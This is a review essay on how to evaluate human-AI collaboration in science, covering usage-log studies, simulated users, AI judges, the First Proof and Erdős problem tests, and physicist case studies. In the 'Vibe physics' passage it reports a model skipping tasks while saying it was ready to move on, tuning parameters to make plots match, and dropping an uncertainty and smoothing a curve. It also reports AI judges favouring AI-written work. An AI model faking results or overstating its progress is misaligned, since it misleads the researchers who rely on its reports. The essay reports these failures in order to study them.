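
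Token counts also miss much of the effort in science. A physicist might spend two days checking a formula the model wrote in one line. Asking people how well the session went doesn't solve this. In the chart task, people who put more into the conversation were more confident in the result, even when its quality was no higher.

### How scientists use a model in practice

The participants in these studies were mostly not scientists, and someone else chose their tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT during their own work. The study comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and gave the scientists free access.

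After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up by asking the model to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific expertise. This suggests they don't treat a first answer as final, especially on harder problems. Each follow-up also gives the model another attempt.

The scientists usually decided what to ask about, too. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, scientists brought a specific question in about 35% of messages about research ideas and an idea to improve in 36%. They asked ChatGPT to propose the question in only 23%. A benchmark supplies the question, so it can't show whether a scientist and a model would have chosen one worth answering.

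Heavy users delegate larger tasks. According to OpenAI, tasks that would take a person at least four hours made up nearly 7% of requests from the top fifth of users in each field, compared with 3.5% of their colleagues' requests. A physicist who delegates half a day's work at once probably has more to check at the end and fewer chances to catch a mistake along the way.

Usage logs can't show what happened after the other two-thirds of requests. The scientist may have used a correct answer, checked it by hand, given up on a wrong one or copied it without reading carefully. The logs contain no answer key and no record of how the scientist or the model would have done alone, so they can't be used to measure uplift or synergy. Reading the messages would have answered some of these questions and could also have given evidence of who contributed what. But to protect privacy, the researchers saw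 only the labels an automatic classifier gave each message, and nobody could check those labels by hand.

The scientists had also signed up for the programme, so they were probably keener on AI than most. Nobody knows how many of the AI's ideas ended up in papers, which Liao calls an important open question in 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese newspaper article based on *Nature*'s coverage. The article also reports that about 45% of the 251 scientists who answered a survey said the time they spend checking and correcting the model limits its value.

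A larger log wouldn't fill these gaps. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude, but session records can't include what the scientists did after leaving the chat.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a time they had used AI to write code. More than half said they checked the code by running it, but few wrote automated tests or asked another person to review it. Running code will reveal a crash but often not a missing factor of two. The researchers' confidence in their checking was unrelated to how they had checked, and depended more on how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

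Scientists may want to check more of an AI system's work than they manage to. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, says that someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods the system used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible.

To connect the logs with results, an evaluator could randomly sample requests and ask the scientists a month later what they did with the answers and whether the answers turned out to be right.

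### Can a simulated researcher replace the human?

A simulated researcher costs far less than a real one, but it can predict joint scores only if it makes the same mistakes as people. It has to leave out the same facts, misread the same things and sometimes reject a correct answer. Language models don't do this reliably without training.

Chang and colleagues tested how well a simulated user could predict the accuracy of real pairs on questions it hadn't seen. They used GPT-4o as the simulator, first with instructions alone and then after training it on the real conversations about 237 other questions. The table shows the correlation with the accuracy of the real pairs:

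| Prediction based on | Pairs using GPT-4o | Pairs using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, replying freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, instructions only | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator predicted the joint result less well than the solo score did. It seldom made the mistakes people make, so it predicted perfect scores on far too many questions. Training helped, but for Llama it raised the correlation only slightly above that of the solo score. To train a simulated physicist the same way, an evaluator would first need many real conversations between physicists and models, on problems with known answers.

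Bean and colleagues' simulated patients, also played by GPT-4o with no extra training, were no better at predicting how real participants would do. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants using the same models. The cases that were hard for them were also different from the ones that were hard for people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, the simulated patients either always chose the right care or never did, while real people's results varied much more.

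*PersonaScienceBench* is designed to add some of this variety. Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran its 200 tasks with 23 model configurations and five versions of the simulated researcher. Four versions have a profile of about 200 characteristics, such as occupation, native language and communication style, and the fifth has no profile. The agent doing the work never sees the profile, so it has to learn about its partner from the conversation. The task and its scoring stay the same across versions.

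The benchmark measures the final result, the share of missing facts that the agent obtains, and how much the agent repeats its own earlier wording. The share of missing facts obtained can show progress that the final result does not. In its failed attempts at tasks with missing specifications, GPT-6 Astra had still obtained every missing fact 20% to 42% of the time when the researcher had a profile, but never when the researcher had none.

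The profiles made little difference to most final scores. For 20 of the 23 configurations, the average score with profiles was within 3 points of the score without one. The largest changes were a gain of 5.3 points for GPT-5 mini and a loss of 5.9 for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9 on physical science and engineering tasks when its partner had an electrical engineer's profile and 66.7 when the partner had none, but the confidence intervals overlap. Most models also attempted each task only once with each profile, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

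The profiles are an odd choice for testing scientific work. Besides the engineer, they include a business manager who designs curricula, someone in finance who knows machine learning, and an agronomist. On a computational biology task, the agent may therefore get feedback from a simulated curriculum designer. The simulator receives the relevant facts about each task, but nobody knows whether it uses them as a biologist would.

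Because the same model plays both the agent and the researcher, misunderstandings may also be rarer than in real life. A model is likely to find its own wording clear and to miss the same gaps in a request whether it is writing or reading it. Shi and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many errors.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their simulated researchers with real ones, and they say a profile is not evidence that the simulation is faithful. *ChatBench* and the medical study did compare simulated users with real ones, but the real users were crowd workers and members of the public. For now, *PersonaScienceBench* is better suited to finding faults in an agent, such as a failure to ask about missing specifications, than to predicting how well the agent would work with a biologist.

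To validate a simulated physicist directly, an evaluator could start by having a dozen physicists work through a set of problems with three or four models, then having the simulation do the same. The evaluator would check whether the simulation ranked the models in the same order and failed on the same problems. The simulation would also have to predict the physicists' results better than the models' solo scores do, because solo scores cost much less to collect.

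## Scoring joint work that has no answer key

When a physicist and a model spend a day planning a survey of distant galaxies, no answer key can show whether their plan is right. Referees can check a proof step by step, but assessing a proposal or a literature review requires judgement. An evaluator has to decide whom to ask for that judgement and how far to trust it.

### Rubrics, rankings and blind panels

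Most evaluators give graders a rubric, which lists the qualities to look for and describes what each score means. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) used a rubric for one-page research plans. Graders gave each plan separate scores from 1 to 5 for clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. For methods, a 5 meant well justified and up to date, a 3 meant acceptable but generic, and a 1 meant unworkable. Such descriptions make it less likely that one grader's 3 is another's 4, but some graders will still be stricter than others.

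Rankings aren't affected by how strict each grader is. A grader who would score three plans for the same project 2, 3 and 4 puts them in the same order as one who would score them 3, 4 and 5. But rankings don't measure how good the plans are, since the best of three poor plans still ranks first, so they can't be used to compare work on different questions. Some evaluators therefore collect both rankings and scores.

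Graders also shouldn't know who produced the work. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) took unusual care to hide this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one research idea each, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. All the ideas followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style before 79 researchers reviewed them. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI's ideas from the human ones. But the AI's ideas were about 30% longer, which rewriting the style may not hide.

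Liu and colleagues also used a template, but their four human reviewers still recognised 79% of the AI-written plans and 72% of the human-written ones. The reviewers looked for round-number timelines, missing citations and informal jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". Before scoring each plan, they had to guess whether a human or an AI had written it, which may have drawn their attention to authorship as they scored. It would be safer to ask for the guess afterwards and check whether the scores depend on it.

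### How far graders agree

Even careful experts often disagree about research ideas. Si and colleagues randomly split their reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The same measure gives 66.0% for papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at the ICLR conference in 2024. Si and colleagues think ideas are harder to judge than papers because they have no results to look at.

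An AI judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, while the AI judge matched a person's choice 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 80%).

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by usually siding with the majority, so a higher agreement rate doesn't mean that the AI judge is better than an expert. If four of five experts prefer the first report, six of the ten possible pairs of experts agree (60%), but anyone who sides with the majority matches four of the five experts (80%). Even with a high agreement rate, the judge may favour one kind of author.

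### Teams with and without AI

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) used both scores and rankings to compare human-AI teams with human-human teams. The 35 student teams, 18 human-AI and 17 human-human, wrote one-page proposals on 20 questions in language processing and machine learning, such as how to tell whether a text was used to train a language model. Each team submitted a first draft and, a week later, a revision, for a total of 70 proposals. Human reviewers and four AI models scored the proposals from 1 to 5 for novelty, feasibility, clarity, breadth of application, correctness and overall quality, and ranked the proposals on each question.

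The human reviewers' average scores for overall quality were:

| | First draft | Revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI teams | 3.39 | 3.52 | +0.13 |
| Human-human teams | 3.29 | 3.53 | +0.24 |

Across both drafts, human reviewers scored the human-AI teams 0.04 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. The difference wasn't significant, but AI could still have moderately helped or hurt. Revision raised scores by 0.18 points on average (0.07 to 0.30), and the two groups' gains didn't differ significantly. A study with this design would need about eight times as many teams to reliably detect a 0.18-point effect of AI.

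The human-AI teams scored somewhat higher on novelty and correctness, and the human-human teams on feasibility, breadth and clarity, but all of these differences could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues don't say how many people reviewed the proposals, or whether the reviewers knew which teams had used AI.

The main weakness of the design is that only one of the 20 questions went to both kinds of team, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. On the other 19, any difference between the teams could come from the questions. A team asked to predict house prices will struggle to look original, with or without AI. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the comparison as an association rather than an effect of AI. The revision result is sounder because each team kept the same question.

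Rankings would normally correct for unequal questions, but here the graders couldn't use them to compare the two kinds of team because the teams seldom answered the same question. With 35 teams and 20 questions, at least five questions must have had only one team, so on those questions the graders could rank only that team's two drafts. With 17 questions, every question could have gone to at least one team of each kind, which would have allowed a fair comparison with the same number of proposals.

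It is also unclear what the AI replaced. The study's questionnaires reached 19 people in the 18 human-AI teams and 31 in the 17 human-human teams, so many human-AI teams were probably one student and a model. If so, the similar scores suggest that a model was about as useful as a second student. The study can't measure uplift or synergy, because neither the students nor the AI worked alone.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could tell human-human proposals from human-AI ones by their methods. To train it, they had GPT-4.1 write two method descriptions for each of 1,000 published papers. One drew on the paper's actual method, to stand in for human-human work, and the other used only the research question, to stand in for human-AI work. On the students' proposals, the classifier was right 66% or 67% of the time, depending on how the text had been prepared, compared with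 51% for always guessing "human-AI".

That is weak evidence of a difference, because a team's two drafts are so similar. If the classifier always gave both drafts the same label, its score would be equivalent to getting about 23 of 35 teams right, and random guessing does at least that well about one time in 20. An evaluator also can't rely on a classifier that is wrong about a third of the time to determine who wrote a given proposal, and would need a record of the contributions made while the team was working.

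### AI judges and AI-assisted work

Since expert panels are slow and expensive, many evaluators have a language model do the grading. Chen and colleagues compared four models with the average of their human panel. For reference, the first row compares individual reviewers with the same average:

| Judge | Average distance from panel's score | Correlation with panel's ranking | Picked the same best proposal |
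|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.61 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.07 | 30% |

Qwen's scores were about as close to the panel's as an individual reviewer's were, yet its rankings were almost unrelated to the panel's. A judge can get this result by giving nearly everything an average score. Claude, by contrast, was 0.83 points too harsh on average but chose the panel's favourite more often than any other model.

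Harshness does little harm if it affects all the work equally, because it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's average from the other's. What matters is whether the judge's bias differs between the groups:

gap seen by AI judge = gap seen by humans + (bias on human-AI work − bias on human-human work)

For GPT-4.1, averaged over all six scores, this gives:

0.133 = 0.000 + (0.293 − 0.160)

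GPT-4.1 scored both groups higher than the human panel did. It rated the human-AI teams 0.13 points above the human-human teams, while the panel found no difference between them.

GPT-4.1 gave an overall score of at least 4 to 34 of the 36 human-AI proposals and 26 of the 34 human-human ones. Its average scores are consistent with it giving those 60 proposals a 4 and the other ten a 3. Its preference for human-AI proposals in the overall scores therefore depends on only ten proposals. Eight of them are from human-human teams, and those eight could have come from as few as four teams.

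The mixing of question and condition also affects this comparison. GPT-4.1 favored human-AI proposals most on breadth of application, where it scored them 0.35 points higher and the human panel scored them 0.16 points lower. The difference may arise only because GPT-4.1 rated those teams' *questions* as broader than the reviewers did.

The study by Liu and colleagues doesn't have this problem. For each of eight projects, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a plan, and three AI models from mid-2025 each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. The average scores were:

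| Graders | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

Both AI judges scored the AI-written plans almost a full point higher than the human ones and preferred them on all eight projects, while the human reviewers preferred the human plan on five. The AI judges identified the author of every plan correctly, but asking them about authorship doesn't seem to have caused the preference, since a model that scored the plans before being asked showed it too. Neither judge favoured its own company's model. The comparison was between plans written by humans alone and plans written by AI alone, so the gap could well be smaller when a person has edited the AI's text.

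The AI judges might in principle be right and the humans wrong. The AI judges favored the AI plans most strongly on clarity and structure, where the rubric reserved the top score for a logical sequence of steps in coherent phases. The AI plans tended to follow a five-phase template, so the AI judges may just have applied the rubric more literally than the humans did.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *LLM-REVal* that style alone can raise a score. They had a language model polish the wording of human-written papers while keeping the content the same. With 40% of the text polished, the average score from an AI reviewer rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. The 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the 0.28-point lead that AI-written papers had over human-written ones in their main comparison, although the sets of papers weren't identical.

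The result of the main comparison is also hard to explain by the quality of the papers. In pairs of papers on the same topic, the AI reviewer scored the AI paper higher 66% of the time and the human paper higher 26% of the time, even though the AI authors had predicted the results of their experiments instead of running them, to save time. When people judged 15 of the pairs with the largest score gaps, they preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%.

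AI judges can sharply reverse experts' rankings. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written drafts of literature reviews above AI-written ones, but an AI judge gave the human drafts 310 points for overall usefulness on a chess-style rating scale and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. The judge agreed moderately with the experts, however, about which drafts covered the right papers.

Hiring human reviewers doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because they may use AI themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were almost fully AI-generated. In a sample of reviews of papers on language models, the average score was 4.43 in AI-written reviews and 4.13 in human-written ones.

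If it's impractical for people to grade everything, an evaluator could have people without access to AI grade a random sample from each arm, then calculate the AI judge's bias separately for each arm. The evaluator could not tell from overall agreement alone whether the judge favors AI-assisted work.

### Judging a plan and judging the finished study

Even a fair panel can misjudge a plan that nobody has tried yet. In the 2024 experiment, reviewers gave the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The researchers may not have offered their best work. Most came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

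A third set of ideas was closer to joint work, because one of the study's researchers picked the best of the AI's ideas by hand. These scored 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the ideas the AI ranked highest and 4.68 for the human ideas. This looks like synergy, but it depends on one person's choices and on reviewers' opinions of untested plans. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and hardly at all with its feasibility (0.10).

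Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first experiment, 19 by humans and 24 by AI. Each spent about 100 hours and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (out of 10) | Human ideas: plan | Human ideas: finished study | AI ideas: plan | AI ideas: finished study |
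|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Between plan and study, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but this difference could be due to chance when the analysis uses one average score per idea. Plan scores were mostly poor predictors of study scores.

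Reviewers of the plans had often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the papers could see weak results, missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing needs. Some AI plans were also impractical in places. Six included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion. Poor execution of the AI ideas is also an unlikely explanation, because reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and thought both had followed the original ideas about equally closely.

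The ideas came from a 2024 model and were only about prompting language models, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems or other fields. Whatever the model, if physicists with AI write higher-rated plans than physicists without it, someone should carry out a random sample of both sets of plans before calling the higher ratings an improvement in research.

Later work has tried to do this with fewer resources. *Beyond Autonomy*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, describes a system that runs AI-generated ideas automatically and uses the results to improve later ones. It also introduces CollabSkill, a rating method meant to separate the human's skill from the agent's, and reports that models rank differently on it than on tests they take alone.

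### When the original authors grade the AI

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the whole study to do. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agent's answers. The agent couldn't look up the results online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

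The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and computing time for experiments. It searched the literature, fixed technical problems and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. But the authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent's early ideas looked good, as in the experiments by Si and colleagues, and the authors thought they were similar to their own. But the agent soon dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, it tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, and when those didn't work, it concluded that no such signal existed. It spent less than half of its budget on each project.

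The agent had AI reviewers read its drafts, and they raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but this feedback didn't fix the papers. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of starting again. It also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts.

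The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known to doubt that AI will soon automate its own research. But the graders' preferences don't fully explain the low scores, since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults and both papers broke the conference's page limit. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same failures. The bigger limitation is that the study included only two projects, both in AI research.

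This arm tested the AI alone, without a human-AI pair for comparison. Many of the failures were errors of judgement, which a researcher might have corrected in a short conversation on the second day. To test this, an evaluator could give a researcher in the same field an hour a day with the agent. The researcher would need to be someone who hadn't worked on the original paper, because an author would already know which approach succeeded.

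### A research sprint without scores

Adding people doesn't guarantee that somebody checks the AI's work. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four applied AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot. A silent observer in each team recorded how people used the AI and what they did with its output.

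All three teams reported that the AI produced material faster than they could read it and decide what to use. Each person also tended to work in a private session that the others couldn't see. One team received an AI-written summary full of unexplained acronyms, and another waited while some of its members chose a dataset. "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work," one participant wrote. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment.

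The observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams accepted one output as it was and modified five. For the other 27, the log doesn't show what happened. The researchers may have used those outputs unchecked or checked them privately, or the observers may have been too busy to write down what the researchers did.

The paper's subtitle is "The AI worked. The research didn't", but nobody scored the research. No team worked without AI, so the sprint can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of a tight deadline, unclear roles or unfamiliar teammates. Four people without AI might also have struggled to write a paper in 100 minutes. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge this and present their observations as hypotheses to test.

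A proper test would randomly assign teams to work without AI, with private AI sessions, or with one AI session that the whole team can see, and would give some teams more time. Blind reviewers would then grade the papers. If the private sessions are the problem, teams that share a session should write better papers than teams with private sessions, even with the same models and deadline.

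## Tests on unsolved and unpublished problems in mathematics and physics

Mathematical proofs are easier to grade than research plans. Mathematicians also have many proved but unpublished results, which can be used as test problems whose answers a model can't look up. First Proof, a project by academic mathematicians, uses such results to test AI. The mathematicians meant to test AI alone, but in the first round nobody could tell how much of the work people had done.

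### First Proof before and after the organisers took control

On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that each question had a proof of about five pages or less, which its author had kept off the internet. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system for about a week, until the organisers released the answers.

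First Proof's rules barred human mathematical input, but nobody enforced them. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked, "How do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes several ways staff helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and style, and for some problems, they picked the best of several attempts.

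The model was also still in training that week. It solved two problems at first, and later versions solved at least three more. A late success could have come from a hint, a better version of the model or just another try. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* adds that the researchers kept no clear transcripts, so nobody can now separate these causes. OpenAI later wrote prompts to imitate what its staff had done, but had tested them on only one of the proofs when it announced them.

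OpenAI initially thought six of its proofs were probably right, then withdrew one. Most experts who checked the solutions from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, judged that it had solved six problems, though the experts disagreed about one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, published the raw prompts and outputs. Together, the two companies solved eight of the ten problems.

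People using public models did much worse. Models had solved two problems in the organisers' own tests, and outside efforts added only one, according to *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). The companies may have had better models, better software around them, or undisclosed human help. Google said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work. If so, Aletheia scored six without human help, though such help may still have contributed to OpenAI's score of five.

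For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave each system all ten problems at once and 24 hours to return its answers, with no further interaction. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call models many times to divide up and check the work.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs under animal code names, with two or three referees for each. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

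A third batch followed in October, under similar rules:

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human help | Against the rules, but unverified | None | None |
| Maximum length of the human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Anonymous proofs, 30 referees | Anonymous proofs, 30 referees |
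| Best entry | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solved by at least one system | About 8 | 7 | 10 |

The best score was six in both February and June, but this doesn't show that February's entrants had relied on human help. The problems were different, and the companies' unreleased models couldn't take part in June. The organisers had also tried the candidate problems on models and dropped two, and those models had failed all ten that remained. Measuring the effect of human help would require running the same system on the same problems with and without a mathematician.

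June's best entry was ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. An API failure kept it from answering one problem. First Proof's later figures imply that it scored seven rather than six. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself solved five problems for $117, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, also solved five, for $4,799.

First Proof also planned a separate community experiment for June and July, starting with two new problems. This time, it asked participants for complete transcripts and a record of the resources they used. But the organisers did not plan to check the proofs or how much people had helped, so the experiment would produce examples of joint work rather than scores.

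First Proof (2026) reports that the best system by October, ProofCouncil built on newer models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A mathematician working with ProofCouncil could have raised its score by at most one problem. The pair might still write better papers, since a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average scores for exposition.

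### Where a mathematician could have helped

First Proof has never scored a human-AI pair, but its June referee reports suggest where one might do better than either party alone. One problem asked for which probabilities p the following inequality always holds:

P(w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p) ≥ p

The v's are independent, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The w's are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The mathematicians who set the problem had noticed a connection to a well-known conjecture, which let them prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil did not find this connection but proved the inequality for p = 2/k for every whole number k ≥ 6. The referees thought this result was new. The two proofs combined cover more values of p than either does alone, although the mathematicians and the AI never worked together.

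Another ProofCouncil proof, about von Neumann algebras, failed even though its approach was right. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair it. The people who set the problem thought a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks to solve it from scratch. Starting from the AI's draft might save time, but the two estimates are for people with different levels of skill.

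The time people spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Two systems solved a problem that had taken its authors four to five months, but no system made substantial progress on one that its author had solved in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. Evaluators therefore can't rely on human solving time alone to choose problems that need a human.

The human partner would also need to know the field well. In one answer, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily deduced the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. In another, it used a real theorem but claimed that a property holds everywhere when the theorem guarantees it only *almost* everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to find this mistake. The systems often explained routine steps at length and hard ones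 briefly, so a reader who checked only a few steps could easily check the routine ones and be falsely reassured.

### DeepMind and the Erdős problems

The First Proof questions already had answers, but hundreds of those left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős did not. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them, and DeepMind tested Aletheia on 700 that the database listed as open. In this evaluation, which Google DeepMind (2026) calls "semi-autonomous", an AI checker first discarded most of the answers, and mathematicians then examined the rest.

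*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), DeepMind's paper on Aletheia, describes how much filtering mathematicians still had to do. Of the 200 answers they graded, 137 were fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. In the remaining 50, the model had typically interpreted the problem in a way that made it trivial.

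The useful share was therefore 6.5% of the graded answers, or less than 2% of the 700 problems. Even after the AI had filtered its own answers, the mathematicians had to read about 15 for each useful one. They then had to search the literature, which already contained solutions to most of the 13 problems. DeepMind counts four open questions that the AI solved autonomously, but DeepMind needed the human graders to tell those solutions apart from the 137 failures.

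Most announcements of AI successes don't include this kind of accounting. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise cautions from a lecture by Terence Tao at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. People announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost or how much mathematicians guided the model. It can also be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

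Tao has also warned that the Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, and that some are "open" only because nobody has looked hard enough for an existing solution. A count of solved problems is therefore a poor measure of how hard they were. Among the early successes, Tao observed that people did more of the work, and AI less, on harder problems. This may be because mathematicians step in when a model fails, which happens more often on hard problems, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that people made those problems solvable.

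To avoid most of these difficulties, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Five models worked on them without human guidance, with $300 for each problem, and had to write their proofs in Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These scores are a good baseline for a joint test because they leave a mathematician plenty of room to improve on them. But a mathematician might work on one of these problems for a year and make no progress, with or without AI.

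### Two physicists who supervised a model

Detailed accounts of single projects show more of what the human does. In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics and described the process in *Vibe physics*. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. The project was to correct the prediction at one point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations break down.

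Schwartz chose the problem because it suited a second-year graduate student and he was confident he could do it himself. He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude text instructions, without editing its files or pasting in his own calculations. He could paste in work from GPT and Gemini if he had given them only text instructions too.

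The three models drafted a plan with 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through the stages in about two and a half hours, although at one point it skipped seven of 14 tasks and said it was ready to move on. By the end of the third day, it had written a 20-page draft with equations and plots that looked professional.

Schwartz then read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. In one plot, Claude had left out a source of uncertainty because the uncertainty seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better. A later draft had a more serious mistake. Claude had taken the central formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and Schwartz needed hours to establish this. Once told which part was wrong, Claude derived the formula again and corrected the results.

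Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run. Claude did each in about five minutes, where a student might have taken two weeks, and each revealed more bugs. GPT and Gemini caught some errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But Schwartz found a few places where all three models had missed the same terms, so agreement among them was useful evidence but couldn't replace a physicist's review.

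The paper took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a student, and concludes that AI made him ten times as fast. His estimate for working alone implies a speedup of about 6 to 11 times, but it is a guess about work he never did, like the self-reports that METR found unreliable among software developers.

A shorter case comes from OpenAI's November 2025 collection of science experiments with GPT-5. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked the model to find hidden symmetries in an equation that describes fields around a rotating black hole, a problem he had recently solved himself. The model first replied that there were no symmetries of interest. Lupsasca then gave it a simpler version, in flat space with no black hole, and it solved that. When he returned to the original equation in the same conversation, the model found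 the symmetries in under 20 minutes.

In this case, a person chose the problem, recognised the wrong answer and thought of the warm-up exercise. Lupsasca could confidently reject the first reply because he already knew the right answer. A physicist who didn't know it might have believed the model and stopped. Schwartz's project is closer to real research because he had to find out that the central formula was wrong, although he chose a problem whose methods he knew well.

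### What a case study can establish

These cases show that in late 2025 a physicist could get a publishable calculation out of a model using only text instructions. One well-documented success is enough to prove that this was possible. Schwartz's account also shows how the project nearly failed, which is useful to anyone designing a larger test. For example, an evaluator who judged the third day's draft by its appearance would have missed the invented results.

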